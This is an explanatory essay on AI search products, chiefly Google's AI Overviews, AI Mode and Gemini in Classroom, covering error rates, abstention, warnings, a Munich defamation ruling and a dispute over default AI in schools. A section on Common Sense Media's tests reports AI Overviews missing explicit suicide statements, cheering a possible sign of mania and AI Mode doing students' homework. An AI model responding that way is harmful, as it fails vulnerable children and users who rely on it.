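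But a company that wanted to please the president could produce the same gap and give the same explanation. A handful of searches by reporters isn't enough to tell which is true. A proper test would ask the same question, in the same words, about many politicians over several days. Grossman and colleagues did something close to this in December 2025, asking what each member of Congress and each losing finalist was known for. AI Overviews appeared on 93.8% of those searches, so Google was not avoiding politicians in general. Nobody has run a similar test with questions about mental fitness.

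In May 2026, just after Google began rolling out a redesigned search page with more AI, it had the opposite problem, and AI Overviews appeared on searches that didn't need them. Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) reports that searching for any of those three words brought up an AI Overview and a lot of blank space instead of the usual dictionary definition. All three are commands a user might give a chatbot, so the model very likely treated the search as an instruction. Engadget's staff, searching in a private browser window, got the definition on one try and the AI Overview on the next.

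The harm was trivial, but the case is a clear example of a trigger error. Google already had a correct definition to show, so *b* was zero or less, and no level of confidence in the AI answer could have justified replacing the definition.

### Blocking the question or letting the model decline

Withholding AI answers by subject can remove much of the harm while withholding few answers. Suppose answers to medical questions make up 5% of a product's AI answers and cause 40% of the harm. Blocking them would remove 40% of the harm, whereas a waitlist that turned away 5% of users at random would remove 5%. Blocking a subject doesn't require retraining the model. Google extended the liver block to reworded searches within hours and could lift it as quickly.

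Blocking answers by subject depends on someone knowing what to block. Google's own monitoring may have prompted the 2024 cut, but the glue and liver blocks followed press reports, and the reworded liver searches stopped showing answers only after journalists had tried them. Subject blocking therefore has the same detection problem as a restricted beta, because a plausible wrong answer that no reporter has noticed will keep appearing.

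Secrecy makes this worse. Hu and colleagues found that Google only sometimes shows a notice when it hides an answer, so readers often can't tell that the company considered its own answer too poor to show. Google has some reason to keep its exact thresholds private, since spammers could use them to aim pages at questions that get AI answers. It has much less reason to withhold a list of blocked subjects, which anyone can roughly work out by searching. Publishing one would have let outsiders check whether questions about Trump fell under a general rule.

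Alternatively, the model itself can decline to answer. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* describes a method in which the model lists the information it needs, judges how well each piece is supported, and answers only if its confidence passes a threshold. The method checks the evidence for each question rather than the question's subject or wording, so it could catch errors that nobody had foreseen, and a doctor's abbreviation would not bypass it. Readers also learn that the system lacks a well-supported answer, which they can't tell from a missing answer box.

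*MuninAI* (2026) reports results for a system that searches documents for research groups. On a set of answerable questions, the open model gpt-oss-20b working alone answered 84.4% and got 51.8% of those answers wrong. Inside MuninAI, it answered 62.8% and got 10.4% of those wrong. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from 437 to 65 while right answers rose from 407 to 563, so much of the improvement came from better searching rather than from withholding answers. With simple retrieval, the same model answered only 126 questions in 1,000 and got 25 of them wrong. On one set of questions that the system should have declined, it still answered between 6% and 14%, depending on the model.

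Having a model judge its own evidence would not have stopped the rocks answer if the model had taken the satirical article seriously. The usual training also discourages models from declining to answer, because it rewards guessing. Each method suits a different part of the threshold formula. A model that examines its sources can estimate *p*, the chance that an answer is right. A rule about subjects can supply *h*, because a company knows before any search that a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong film date. A search engine could combine the two by requiring stronger evidence for medical answers than for answers about films, and showing links when the evidence falls short.

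Another option is for the model to give an uncertain answer with a caveat in the text. This loses fewer correct answers than not answering, but wrong answers still appear, and readers are protected only if they notice the caveat and check the answer.

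## What users do with confident answers, warnings and beta labels

Caveats, source links, disclaimers and beta labels all leave the wrong answer on the screen. They reduce harm only if the reader responds to them, so in the harm formula they affect just one term, the share of errors acted on. Suppose readers check a share *c* of the wrong answers they see, a share *d* of those checks reveals the error, and readers act on a share *a* of the errors they haven't caught. Then:

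share of errors acted on = (1 − *c* × *d*) × *a*

If ordinary searchers check 1% of wrong answers and half of their checks reveal the error, 99.5% of the errors go uncaught. If careful testers check 40% of wrong answers with the same success rate, 80% of the errors still go uncaught. Forty times as much checking therefore cuts the harm by only about a fifth. Half of all checks could quite possibly fail, because the linked pages often can't settle whether an answer is right, as with the opening date of Bob Marley's museum.

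### Faster searches and missed errors

Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran two randomised online experiments. In the first, participants researched and compared products using either a search tool built on a language model or an ordinary search engine. Aral and colleagues, who summarise the results, report that people using the language-model tool took half as long and made fewer queries. Their decisions were about as accurate as those of people using ordinary search when the model was right, but they tended to accept its errors when it was wrong.

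This supplies some of the baseline missing from the counts of wrong answers. At least when people were comparing products, the benefit of a correct AI answer was the time it saved, since people with an ordinary search engine got equally good results. Under the threshold formula from the trigger rule, showing an answer with a 9% chance of error helps on average if a wrong answer does less than about ten times as much harm as a right one does good. Someone who saves two minutes per correct answer therefore benefits as long as the average error is less harmful than losing about 20 minutes, assuming ordinary search would not have misled them too. An error about a film's release date does far less harm than that, while an error about a drug dose can do far more.

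Checking even half of an AI search tool's answers can cancel the time it saves. If an ordinary search takes four minutes and the AI tool takes two, a person who confirms every AI answer with an ordinary search spends six minutes per question. Confirming half the answers takes four minutes per question on average, the same as not using the tool. A respondent in the survey by Kelley and colleagues complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI", which is correct on these numbers. People who use AI search to save time have to leave most answers unchecked, so following a warning to check everything would remove their reason for using it.

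### Links raise trust whether or not they are right

Source links, which are meant to make checking easier, also affect people who never click them. Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral tested this in a large randomised experiment on a sample representative of the US population. On average, participants trusted AI search less than ordinary search. Adding reference links and citations raised their trust significantly, even when the links were wrong or invented by the model.

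According to Aral and colleagues, references raised trust more among people with less education and among those who worked outside the technology industry. Early users of a restricted beta tend to be technology enthusiasts, so a company that measured trust among them would probably underestimate how much references raise the public's trust.

Aral and colleagues want every significant claim in an AI summary to have its own link to the passage that supports it. This would make claims quicker to check and should raise both *c* and *d*. But by the logic of the earlier experiment, the links would also make claims seem more reliable, including false ones. Whether the links help depends on how many people follow them.

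Very few users open the sources cited in AI answers. In July 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published an analysis of the browsing records of 900 American adults. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to a Google results page with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to a page without one. They clicked a source link in the summary in 1% of visits, which Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* reports as about 1% of users. If 90 of 1,000 AI answers were wrong and readers opened a source 1% of the time, they would open a source for about one of the 90 wrong answers.

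The fall from 15% to 8% does not prove that the summaries caused people to click less. Summaries appear mostly on searches phrased as questions, which a search engine can often answer on the results page even without a summary. Aral and colleagues make the same point about a similar analysis, in which the median share of searches that ended without a click was 80% with an AI Overview and 60% without. But the cause matters little for estimating how often people check the answers. In at least nine visits out of ten, readers of an AI summary opened none of the linked pages.

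### What people say about checking

People describe themselves as much more careful than they appear to be in Pew's click data. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 75% of those who gave a usable answer said they checked the output of generative AI at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. A quarter said they compared it with other sources, in some cases by opening the links that came with the answer. Pew recorded source clicks on fewer than 13% of visits, so 13% of searchers can't be opening a source every time unless those people search much less than others.

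Some of the gap between reported checking and Pew's click figures has innocent explanations. The survey asked about generative AI in general, including work tasks, where an error can embarrass the person who passes it on. Several respondents gave that as their reason for checking, and one had to check under company rules. People can also check by running a second search or asking an expert, and Pew's click figures include neither. Some answers, such as the height of a mountain someone was idly curious about, don't need checking. The survey may also overstate checking, because many respondents gave no usable answer about it and those who did may be more careful than the rest. "Sometimes" can also mean once a month. The true rate of checking AI search answers is probably above Pew's 1% and well below what people report.

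Some people said they didn't check AI answers because they used AI only for things that didn't matter. Others trusted it because it draws on the whole web, though the advice to eat rocks also came from the web. Some had checked at first but stopped once the answers kept turning out to be right.

Checking the first few answers and then stopping if they are right is reasonable for each person but bad for catching errors. With an error rate of 9%, someone who carefully checks their first ten answers has a 39% chance of finding no mistakes (0.91¹⁰). At an error rate of 1%, the chance is 90%. So as a product improves, more users find no mistakes and stop checking, and a larger share of the remaining errors goes uncaught. The improvement is still worthwhile. If users catch a fifth of errors at a 9% error rate and none at 1%, uncaught errors fall from 7.2% of answers to 1%. But a company can't rely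 on users to keep checking as carefully as its early testers did.

Knowing that AI makes mistakes does not make people distrust it much. In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Compared with people who were not at all familiar with generative AI, those who were very familiar with it had 2.6 times the odds of saying that it often makes mistakes, and 2.3 times the odds of trusting its results. Both figures control for how excited or concerned people were and how useful they thought AI was. People could hold both views if they think AI is often wrong in general but right about the question they are asking.

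### Marking the doubtful parts

A warning that covers every answer can't help a reader decide which one to check. In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested a more specific warning. For some participants, they used colour to highlight information in the model's answer that might be wrong, based on the model's confidence. These participants spotted wrong information much more often and made more accurate decisions than those who saw no highlighting, while most other measures stayed the same. Aral and colleagues report that such signals reduced overreliance without slowing people down.

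Highlighting doubtful answers helps readers catch more errors with the same amount of checking. Suppose 9 answers in 100 are wrong, and the software marks 15 answers as doubtful, including 6 of the wrong ones. A reader who checks only the marked answers can catch 6 errors, while checking 15 answers at random would reach only one or two wrong answers on average.

The other 3 wrong answers now look safer because they are unmarked. How serious this is depends on how well the mark separates right answers from wrong ones. The model's own hedges would be a poor basis for it, because most wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* had none. A separately calculated confidence score may do better, but a company would have to test it on real questions before showing it to users.

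Li and Aral's results are less encouraging. They also tried highlighting the model's confidence in its conclusions, and participants became less willing to trust and share the information whether that confidence was high or low. If even a "very sure" label makes people more suspicious, they are reacting to the reminder that the software might be wrong, not to the level of confidence shown, and would doubt right answers along with wrong ones.

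Spatharioti and colleagues measured whether people made the right choice in a task with a known answer, while Li and Aral measured how far people trusted what they read and would pass it on. Someone can trust an answer less and still make a better choice. For a company deciding whether to release a product, the first measure is more closely tied to harm, so the case for highlighting is still fairly good. But the participants were doing a set task, probably with more attention than a person searching on a phone in a shop, and the effect in daily use could be much smaller.

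German politicians may soon test this on a large scale. The federal states are consulting on a new treaty on digital media that would require providers of AI information services to show how certain their answers about news and politics are. At a conference in November 2026, Thorsten Welling, who coordinates the states' broadcasting commission, called this a "probability index", according to *Funke-Verlegerin Becker kritisiert Google wegen KI-Suche*. An index that is high for nearly every answer would not help readers judge the answers, and an index based on the model's own estimate would reproduce the model's overconfidence. Outdated information, a frequent cause of errors in news answers, could also score high, because a model may repeat it with complete confidence.

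### Which warnings people like

Most AI products use a general sentence such as "AI can make mistakes" instead of marking particular claims. Kelley and colleagues showed respondents sample texts of this kind and asked them to highlight separately the words they liked or found helpful and those they disliked or found unhelpful. Some texts were as long as a paragraph on a company's website, and others were short enough to fit beside an answer.

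Respondents preferred instructions such as "Verify the results" to statements that AI makes mistakes or can be inaccurate. They also liked invitations to give feedback and statements that AI is constantly improving. They particularly disliked being told that its results can be inconsistent. Kelley and colleagues therefore advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to tell users clearly how to check results. They also say newcomers may need to see the warning more often than regular users.

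The exercise doesn't show which warnings work, because it recorded what people liked and not what they did afterwards. People could even prefer less effective warnings. A warning that makes someone doubt an answer they were about to use is unwelcome, while a sentence about constant improvement is pleasant partly because the reader doesn't have to do anything about it. Three of the five researchers work for Google and the other two for the research institute of the Ad Council, which produces public-service advertising. Google would benefit from a finding that it need not keep telling people its answers may be wrong. The advice to replace vague warnings with practical ones is still sensible, since most people already know AI makes mistakes.

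The preference for feedback requests is also useful because these requests could lead users to report more bad answers. By the detection formula, doubling the share of bad answers that users report would halve the number that appear before a company investigates, even if the request made nobody more sceptical.

Many respondents also wanted information that no disclaimer gives: how often AI is wrong, which kinds of question it handles best, and how exactly they were supposed to check its answers. A search company could answer the first two questions from its own tests. If the tests supported it, a label such as "About one in ten answers to hard factual questions is wrong, and medical answers are wrong more often" would give readers far more information than "AI can make mistakes". Companies would also find it much harder to put that label on a product that is on by default.

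People know less about how companies make and release these products than about the products' mistakes. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans short stories about failures of an imaginary chatbot called Waso, such as inventing a source. The 24 stories covered 12 kinds of failure. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in the output, such as hallucinations, but often unaware of those that began with a developer's choices about design and release. Kelley and colleagues, who cite the survey, describe public awareness of visible mistakes as low to moderate, since only 27% of respondents mentioned hallucinations. Either way, a label that warns of mistakes covers the risk people know best. Readers may still not know whether the company measured a high error rate on certain subjects and released the feature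 anyway.

### Testers and small print

Companies often defend an early release by saying they labelled it a beta or an experiment. This defence has some force for testers who signed up, because they chose to accept the risk, probably read at least one explanation, can stop at any time, and may enjoy finding faults. Microsoft got its most useful information about Bing Chat from such testers.

It is less clear whether volunteers are also harder to fool. Li and Aral's results suggest that people who work in technology are less easily swayed by links. But people join waitlists because a product excites them, and in the survey by Kelley and colleagues, people who were very or extremely excited about generative AI had 9.4 times the odds of trusting its results, compared with people who were not excited. Neither study directly compared beta testers with the public, so volunteers may be more forgiving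 of mistakes but no better at noticing them.

Ordinary searchers have not opted in to AI answers. In February 2026 The Guardian reported that Google's warning on AI Overviews about health appeared only after the reader clicked to see more of the answer, and then at the bottom, in smaller and lighter type. Readers who stopped after the first few lines would not see it.

Even an excellent label could not make up for the roughly 2,300-fold difference in wrong answers between Google's search engine and a beta with a million users. If a label stopped nine out of ten people who would otherwise have acted on an error, Google's default-on product would still cause about 230 times as much harm as the unlabelled beta. To match the beta, the label would have to stop all but one in 2,300. No warning comes close to that, so labels are cheap and worth having, but they cannot replace limiting how many people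 see the answers.

Apple's news summaries are a good test of the beta defence because Apple described the software as a beta and users had to turn it on. The summaries were part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for newer Apple devices released in autumn 2024, and condensed several notifications into a line or two. In December the BBC complained to Apple about a summary of its alerts that falsely told iPhone users that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health-insurance executive, had shot himself. In early January 2025, before the darts player Luke Littler had played in the world championship final, another summary said he had won the title.

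Apple replied that the features were in beta and promised an update that would make it clearer when Apple Intelligence had written the text. Within two weeks, on 16 January, it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software. It extended the suspension to the public version later that month.

Apple Intelligence is not a search engine, but it misreported a real source, the same fault that produced the false claim about abortion and infection. The "beta" label failed because it was in the wrong place. Users may have read it when they turned the feature on in the settings, but the false headline appeared weeks later on the locked screen, beside the BBC's logo, with nothing to suggest opening the article to check. The label also did nothing for Mangione or the BBC, whose reputations were at stake and who had not signed up for the feature.

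### The Munich ruling

Google argued in a German court that users know better than to trust its AI answers, and lost. The case concerned the two Munich publishers whom AI Overviews had tied to scams. According to the judgment of the city's regional court, LG München I (2026), someone searched on 20 January 2026 for the name of the publishers' online shop together with *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete suggested that word after the shop's name.

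The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It described how customers unwittingly ended up with paid subscriptions and advised readers to send written objections to debt collectors. A second overview, six days later, added a claim about unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls. The software had mixed up the publishers with other companies. The first source in both overviews was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

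The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day, saying it could not process complaints sent to that address and referring them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious companies.

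At the hearing on 23 April, Google argued that users could check the answer against its links and generally knew they had to, because nobody should blindly trust information generated with AI. Even assuming this was true, the judges rejected the defence because a speaker usually remains liable for a statement even if the audience could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. If a headline makes sense by itself, the publisher can't rely on a correction inside. The judges held that an AI Overview works the same way because it gives a complete answer with no hint that it may be unreliable, so readers have no reason to check.

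They added that Google's argument undermined its own product, because AI Overviews would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if everyone treated them as unreliable and opened every link. The same trade-off between saving time and checking answers appears in the experiments.

The evidence on how often people check sources supports the judges. Google was right that people know generative AI makes mistakes, at least in the United States, where seven in ten say it does so at least sometimes. But it was wrong to infer that this knowledge protects them, since readers open a source under an AI summary in about one visit in a hundred. Even checking might not have helped much in this case, because a reader who opened the law firm's article would have found a real warning about a real scam and would have had to notice that it didn't name the publisher.

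A clearer warning might have weakened one step in the court's reasoning, because the judges relied partly on the absence of any hint of unreliability. It probably would not have changed the result, because they classed the overview as Google's own statement for other reasons that a disclaimer does not affect. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains these reasons in detail. The overview had its own wording and structure, and it made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. If Google were not responsible for those claims, nobody would be, because the owners of the linked pages had never made them.

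The court issued its judgment on 28 May and, according to Sonntagsblatt's *Landgericht München*, announced it on a Friday in June. It prohibited Google from repeating a list of false claims about the publishers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs. Google had argued that the texts stopped appearing after its system was updated through machine learning, but the judges thought they could return. Google also pointed to customers' online complaints about subscriptions that the publisher had not fulfilled. The judges replied that posting a complaint on a review site does not prove it is true, and that these complaints did not support the claim about subscription traps in any case.

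The publishers won only part of their case. PPC Land reports that the court refused to ban a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency, because they had not shown it to be false and it was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it true. The court also refused to ban a sentence that appeared in neither overview, even if readers might have inferred it.

Google plans to appeal the ruling and says the case concerned "specific and narrow" errors, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). A spokesperson had earlier said that the vast majority of AI Overviews give correct information and that the company would examine the decision carefully, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Landgericht* reports. The injunction is preliminary, so a higher court could still decide the whole question differently.

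Other German courts had already moved in this direction. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the overview was not false. On 29 September a Hamburg court prohibited Google from showing an overview containing invented harsh customer criticism of a company, according to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026). The Hamburg judges also attributed the text directly to Google, but held that Google has to act only once the victim shows specifically that a statement is false. A claim in Berlin over trademarks in AI search results failed a few days after the Munich judgment, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) and kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II*.

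The Munich judges left open whether Google's duty to check begins only with a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice. This matters for errors that vary from one search to the next. Under the Hamburg rule, Google doesn't have to act until a company has found the false answer, recorded it and proved it wrong, and readers go on seeing it in the meantime. The two Munich overviews were six days apart and contained partly different accusations against the same publisher. An injunction lists particular claims, so a new false accusation would probably need a new complaint.

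## Opt-in, default and off switch: who gets AI search

Google provides no setting that removes AI Overviews from its results, so people who don't want AI answers have less recourse than the Munich publishers, who could take Google to court over one. Kerr (2024) interviewed several of these people six months after the launch for *Google's AI Overview has no opt-out. That's making some people unhappy*. One, a family doctor in Philadelphia, takes regular online tests in which she may use the internet but not AI, and a search can now bring up an AI answer to the test question. She wanted a button to "turn it off and leave it off".

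### Four ways to let people in

Suppose 100 million people use a search engine, 1% of them would pay for AI answers, and 3% would go into the settings to turn them on or off.

| Arrangement | Who decides | People who see AI answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The user | 3 million | AI Overviews as a trial, 2023 |
| Paid | The user | 1 million | ChatGPT search at its launch |
| On by default, with an off switch | The company, unless the user objects | 97 million | DuckDuckGo's AI answers |
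| On by default, with no off switch | The company | 100 million | AI Overviews since May 2024 |

Nearly all of the difference in exposure between opt-in and default release comes from people who never change the setting. In this example, turning AI search on by default multiplies exposure by 32, and adding an off switch reduces that exposure by only 3%.

The arrangements also differ in who ends up using AI search. People who opt in tend to be enthusiasts, who may trust AI too readily but know they are trying something new. A paywall selects for people with money and interest, neither of which helps them spot a wrong answer. People who use an off switch are mostly those who already distrust AI answers. Suppose they would act on 2% of the errors they saw, compared with 10% for everyone else. If they made up 3% of users and all switched the feature off, the number of errors acted on would fall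 by only about 0.6%.

An off switch is therefore a weak safety measure, but it lets people refuse AI search, and the company can learn something from how many refuse that it can't learn from satisfaction ratings. A Google spokesman told Kerr that people find AI Overviews helpful, but did not answer her questions about why there was no opt-out. Patrick Hall, who studies data ethics at George Washington University, called an opt-out "just a simple best practice" and suspected that Google left it out because the summaries keep people on its pages.

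### From trial to everyone

OpenAI took a little over six months to move ChatGPT search from a waitlist to everyone. It opened the SearchGPT prototype to about 10,000 testers in July 2024, began the paid release on 31 October, dropped the payment requirement on 16 December and opened search to people without an account on 5 February 2025. Even then, people got its AI answers only if they went to ChatGPT and asked a question.

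Google tested AI Mode for about eleven weeks before it started releasing it to everyone in the United States. In March 2025 it offered the feature to people who signed up through Search Labs, its program for experiments, starting with subscribers to its paid AI plan. At the start of May it dropped the Labs waitlist and began showing the AI Mode tab to a small share of Americans who had not signed up. The nationwide release began on 20 May, and that August Google added 180 more countries and territories. The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google’s AI Search poses an “unacceptable risk”* reports that Google made AI Mode available to everyone immediately, omitting this trial.

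AI Overviews also began as an opt-in trial in Search Labs, in 2023, but in May 2024 Google went straight from this trial to turning them on by default in the United States. The Labs switch remained, but CNET's *Can You Turn Off Google Search's AI Overviews?* found that it could only add AI Overviews on more topics, and that turning it off had no effect on the ordinary results page. Volunteers could therefore opt out during the trial but not after it ended.

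### Common Sense Media's tests

Children have the least say in which of these arrangements applies to them. According to a survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, three-quarters of Americans aged 9 to 17 use the AI summaries in search results. In July 2026 it published the results of more than 2,600 test interactions with AI Overviews and AI Mode, some of them on accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old with Google's SafeSearch filter on. The tests covered both features because a child who asks an AI Overview a follow-up question moves into AI Mode without choosing its tab.

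Common Sense Media rated Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode an "unacceptable risk", its worst rating. Grabenstein (2026), in *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds*, reports that AI Overviews failed to recognise 29% of explicit statements referring to suicide and half of the indirect ones. When a tester boasted of going three days without sleep, a possible sign of mania, the AI Overview replied "grindset locked in!" Both features also gave different answers to identical questions, confidently invented facts and relied on unvetted social media posts. AI Mode did better in some tests. In response to disclosures of substance abuse from a child's account, it offered a hotline or medical referral 77% of the time, compared with 63% for AI Overviews.

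Google objected that the report "tests a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" that do not reflect how people use Search. It also said that it could not reproduce or verify many of the responses, that Search has strong safety guardrails, and that parents can turn Search off.

The first objection is right that the results don't show how often an ordinary child gets a dangerous answer, because the testers chose risky subjects. But a child who types a suicidal statement needs a safe response however rare such searches are, and for that child the 29% is the relevant figure. The trouble with reproducing the responses may come from the inconsistency that the testers themselves reported. The Next Web raises another possible weakness, that the testers used consumer accounts instead of school ones, but adds that Google confirmed the AI experience was the same for all users.

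Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at the organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute, told Grabenstein that other products built on Google's Gemini models more consistently directed young people at risk to a trusted adult or counsellor. He inferred that Google may have chosen a cheaper and faster model for its most-used feature, but said "we don't know".

AI Mode also completed all 180 homework assignments that testers gave it, which was not an error in the usual sense. In the threshold formula for the trigger rule, *b* is the value of a right answer. It can be negative for a student who is supposed to work the answer out, and in that case even an accurate answer does harm. Much of the argument about AI search in schools concerns this kind of harm, which a lower error rate would not reduce.

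### Gemini arrives in Google Classroom

Google dominates technology in American schools through its Chromebook software and Google Classroom, where teachers post assignments and students hand them in. According to THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024), Google gave teenagers access to its Gemini chatbot on personal accounts in November 2023 but held back school accounts to collect feedback and build more controls. In 2024 it opened Gemini to school accounts for students aged 13 and over, and administrators could turn it on or off.

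A year later Google planned to reverse the default. In *Google Workspace for K-12*, LHRIC warned schools that Google would turn Gemini on for existing customers who had not opted out by 1 August 2025. Torney reports in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that Google did not make the change that year.

Google (2026) scheduled Gemini in Classroom to be released to users of all ages on 10 August 2026 on the web and 17 August on mobile devices. Previously, it had been on by default only for students aged 18 and over. The change applied to schools that already let students use the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. Each release was to take one to three days, with no gradual increase in the share of schools. In a new tab, students could get help with assignments and generate study guides, quizzes and images.

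Education Week (2026) reports that Google defended itself by saying it had announced the plan in June and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. Both points are true, but they only help if administrators notice. Derek Moore, chief technology officer of the school district in Palo Alto, California, said "we seem to be the last to know". His district allowed high school students to use Gemini only for purposes their teachers had approved. The Indian Express' *Google brings Gemini AI to students of all ages through Classroom* also quotes James O'Hagan, who runs digital services for a Wisconsin district: "The default should be permission, not adoption."

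An opt-out for administrators works like an opt-out for users, except that one administrator's inattention can expose thousands of children to AI search. Google had also treated a school's approval of one AI service as approval of another. In September New York and Los Angeles, the country's two largest school districts, announced one-year limits on students' use of generative AI. New York banned it for students up to eighth grade and restricted it in high school, and Los Angeles banned it on school devices in every grade.

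### Search with AI, or no Search

On 3 November Google conceded on the default, announcing that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would be off for school-age students until an administrator turned them on. It planned to test the changes with a small group of American schools that month and release them more widely in early 2027.

The condition attached to Search started the larger dispute. Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, told The New York Times that "Search and A.I. are deeply integrated" and that students at a school that banned AI would not have access to Search. A few days later, Google said the rule was narrower than he had suggested. *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026) reports that a school can turn off the Gemini chatbot and keep Search, but cannot have Search without its built-in AI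 features.

Google plans to replace AI Overviews on school accounts with a mode called Guided Learning, which takes students through a problem with questions and examples. According to Chalkbeat's *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* (2026), reviewers at Common Sense Media found that the original version of Guided Learning showed promise but would still complete homework and essays. Google said the new version was more rigorous and that students would not be able to switch back to ordinary Gemini within Classroom.

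Google said the announcement gave "schools more choice, not less". Compared with August this is partly true, because no student gets Gemini unless somebody at the school decides to allow it. The new default matters much less for Search, because few administrators will leave students without the search engine they use every day. Suppose that 20 of 100 districts want AI answers for their students and that 90 think they can't manage without Google Search. About 90 districts would turn on AI answers if one switch controlled both, compared with 20 if the switches were separate.

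Eisha Buch of Common Sense Media called Google's policy a "choice that isn't really a choice". New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of using its monopoly power to force AI into schools, and Senator Ed Markey wrote to its chief executive demanding that the company reverse the policy. Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called it a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage", according to Merod (2026), *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*. More than 500 Google employees signed a petition to let schools turn off AI and keep Search, according to Engadget's *LA school district blocks Google's AI search features*.

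### Districts make their own off switch

Los Angeles schools had already disabled AI Mode on students' devices at the start of the school year. On Friday 13 November, several parents spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee, and by the following Monday AI Overviews had also disappeared from the devices. KSL's *Los Angeles schools block Google's AI features, consider dropping tech giant's products* reports that the district made no formal announcement. Campaigners asked parents for videos of laptop screens to confirm the change.

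The district used another company's filter, without Google's involvement. IBTimes UK's *'We Won'* reports that officials would not name the supplier or explain the method. Nick Melvoin, a board member, suggested that secrecy could keep Google from finding a way around the filter.

New York then turned off Google's AI search features on school-issued devices while it continued talks with the company, its schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, said on 3 December. Chalkbeat's *Can your child still access Google AI on school devices?* (2026) reports that officials did this quietly and without Google's approval. Fairfax County in Virginia and Madison in Wisconsin have also blocked Google's AI tools.

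By mid-November, Chicago's school district had blocked Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude for students, but AI Overviews still appeared in their searches. On 3 December its chief information officer, Ed Wagner, told a board committee that his office would update its filters that night, test them for a week and then use them across the district, according to *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* (Kelleher, 2026).

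These blocks are fragile because they depend on a filter recognising the AI answer on a page that Google can redesign at any time. If the filter stopped working, the district might learn of it only from a student or parent. The Los Angeles block also doesn't apply to personal devices. New York officials said that students who log in to school accounts on their own devices may still see AI answers, and asked parents to report problems. In the new year, Google could cut off Search for schools that refuse its AI, which would make the filters useless.

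All three cities are considering other search engines, though none had announced a switch by 3 December. The New Republic's *Google’s Attempt to Force Schools to Use Its AI Tools Is Backfiring* names DuckDuckGo and Bing as options because both let users disable AI answers. Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer in Los Angeles, said the district could change its default search engine "literally overnight". Chalkbeat expects a change to be difficult for New York because its schools rely heavily on Google Classroom.

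Scott Strickland, a technology official in New York City's education department, said many of the city's other suppliers had agreed to turn off AI features because the city buys software only from companies that comply with its data and security policies. He called Google an "outlier".

### Integration or tying

Google says search and AI can't be separated, and there may be no version of Google Search entirely free of AI, because language models help it interpret queries and find pages. But the schools are asking only for a results page without a written answer at the top, which Google already produces constantly. Its rule for when to show AI Overviews left them off about 86% of the trending searches in Xu and colleagues' audit. Google also offers a "Web" filter that shows only links, although users can reach it only after a search, when the AI Overview has already appeared. With the Los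 Angeles filter in place, students could still use the page without the AI answer. Google's reason for not offering schools such a page permanently therefore can't be a lack of technical ability.

Google can more plausibly argue that it is entitled to decide what its product is, and that schools that dislike it can go elsewhere. Kelanic's remark supports this, because it is hard to coerce customers who can leave overnight. Critics reply that few schools can leave. In a lawsuit discussed below, parents estimate that about 80% of American classrooms use Chromebooks, and Buch put the likelihood of schools avoiding Google Search at "slim to none".

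Eight parents filed a federal lawsuit in Texas on 1 December asking the court to remove Gemini from Google's education products, or at least to keep it off until a parent consents. They seek no damages. IBTimes UK's *Google Faces Federal Lawsuit as US Parents Seek Gemini AI's Removal* reports that they also want school administrators to be able to disable AI Overviews and AI Mode, and an order preventing Google from making Search conditional on its AI products. Their complaint resembles what antitrust lawyers call tying, in which a seller supplies one product only to customers who also take another. A tying claim requires two separate products and market power over the first. A judge has not yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action. Google said it gives schools control over classroom technology and would review the claims.

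Three Democratic members of Congress asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Google. According to CBS News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools*, they alleged in a letter that Google was using its dominance in search to "coerce schools" and to get ahead of competitors that sell AI tutoring. They also complained that Google was treating students as "guinea pigs", since the company says it is still refining Guided Learning. That complaint fits the August release better than the November plan, which starts with a small group of schools.

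Website owners had faced a similar choice for years. Engadget's *Online publishers face a dilemma* reported in 2024 that sites that kept their articles out of Google's AI answers also disappeared from features such as snippets. The study service Chegg and the media company Penske later sued Google under antitrust law, and to win they had to show that AI Overviews and Search are separate products. A judge in Washington ruled that they are one integrated product and dismissed the suits about a month before Google's announcement to schools.

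Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google for more than a decade until 2022, thinks the two events may be connected. She told NPR in *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026) that an off switch for schools would be "evidence that they can be separated", which would undermine the company's win. The antitrust experts NPR consulted were not entirely convinced but did not dismiss the theory. Google did not answer NPR's questions about it.

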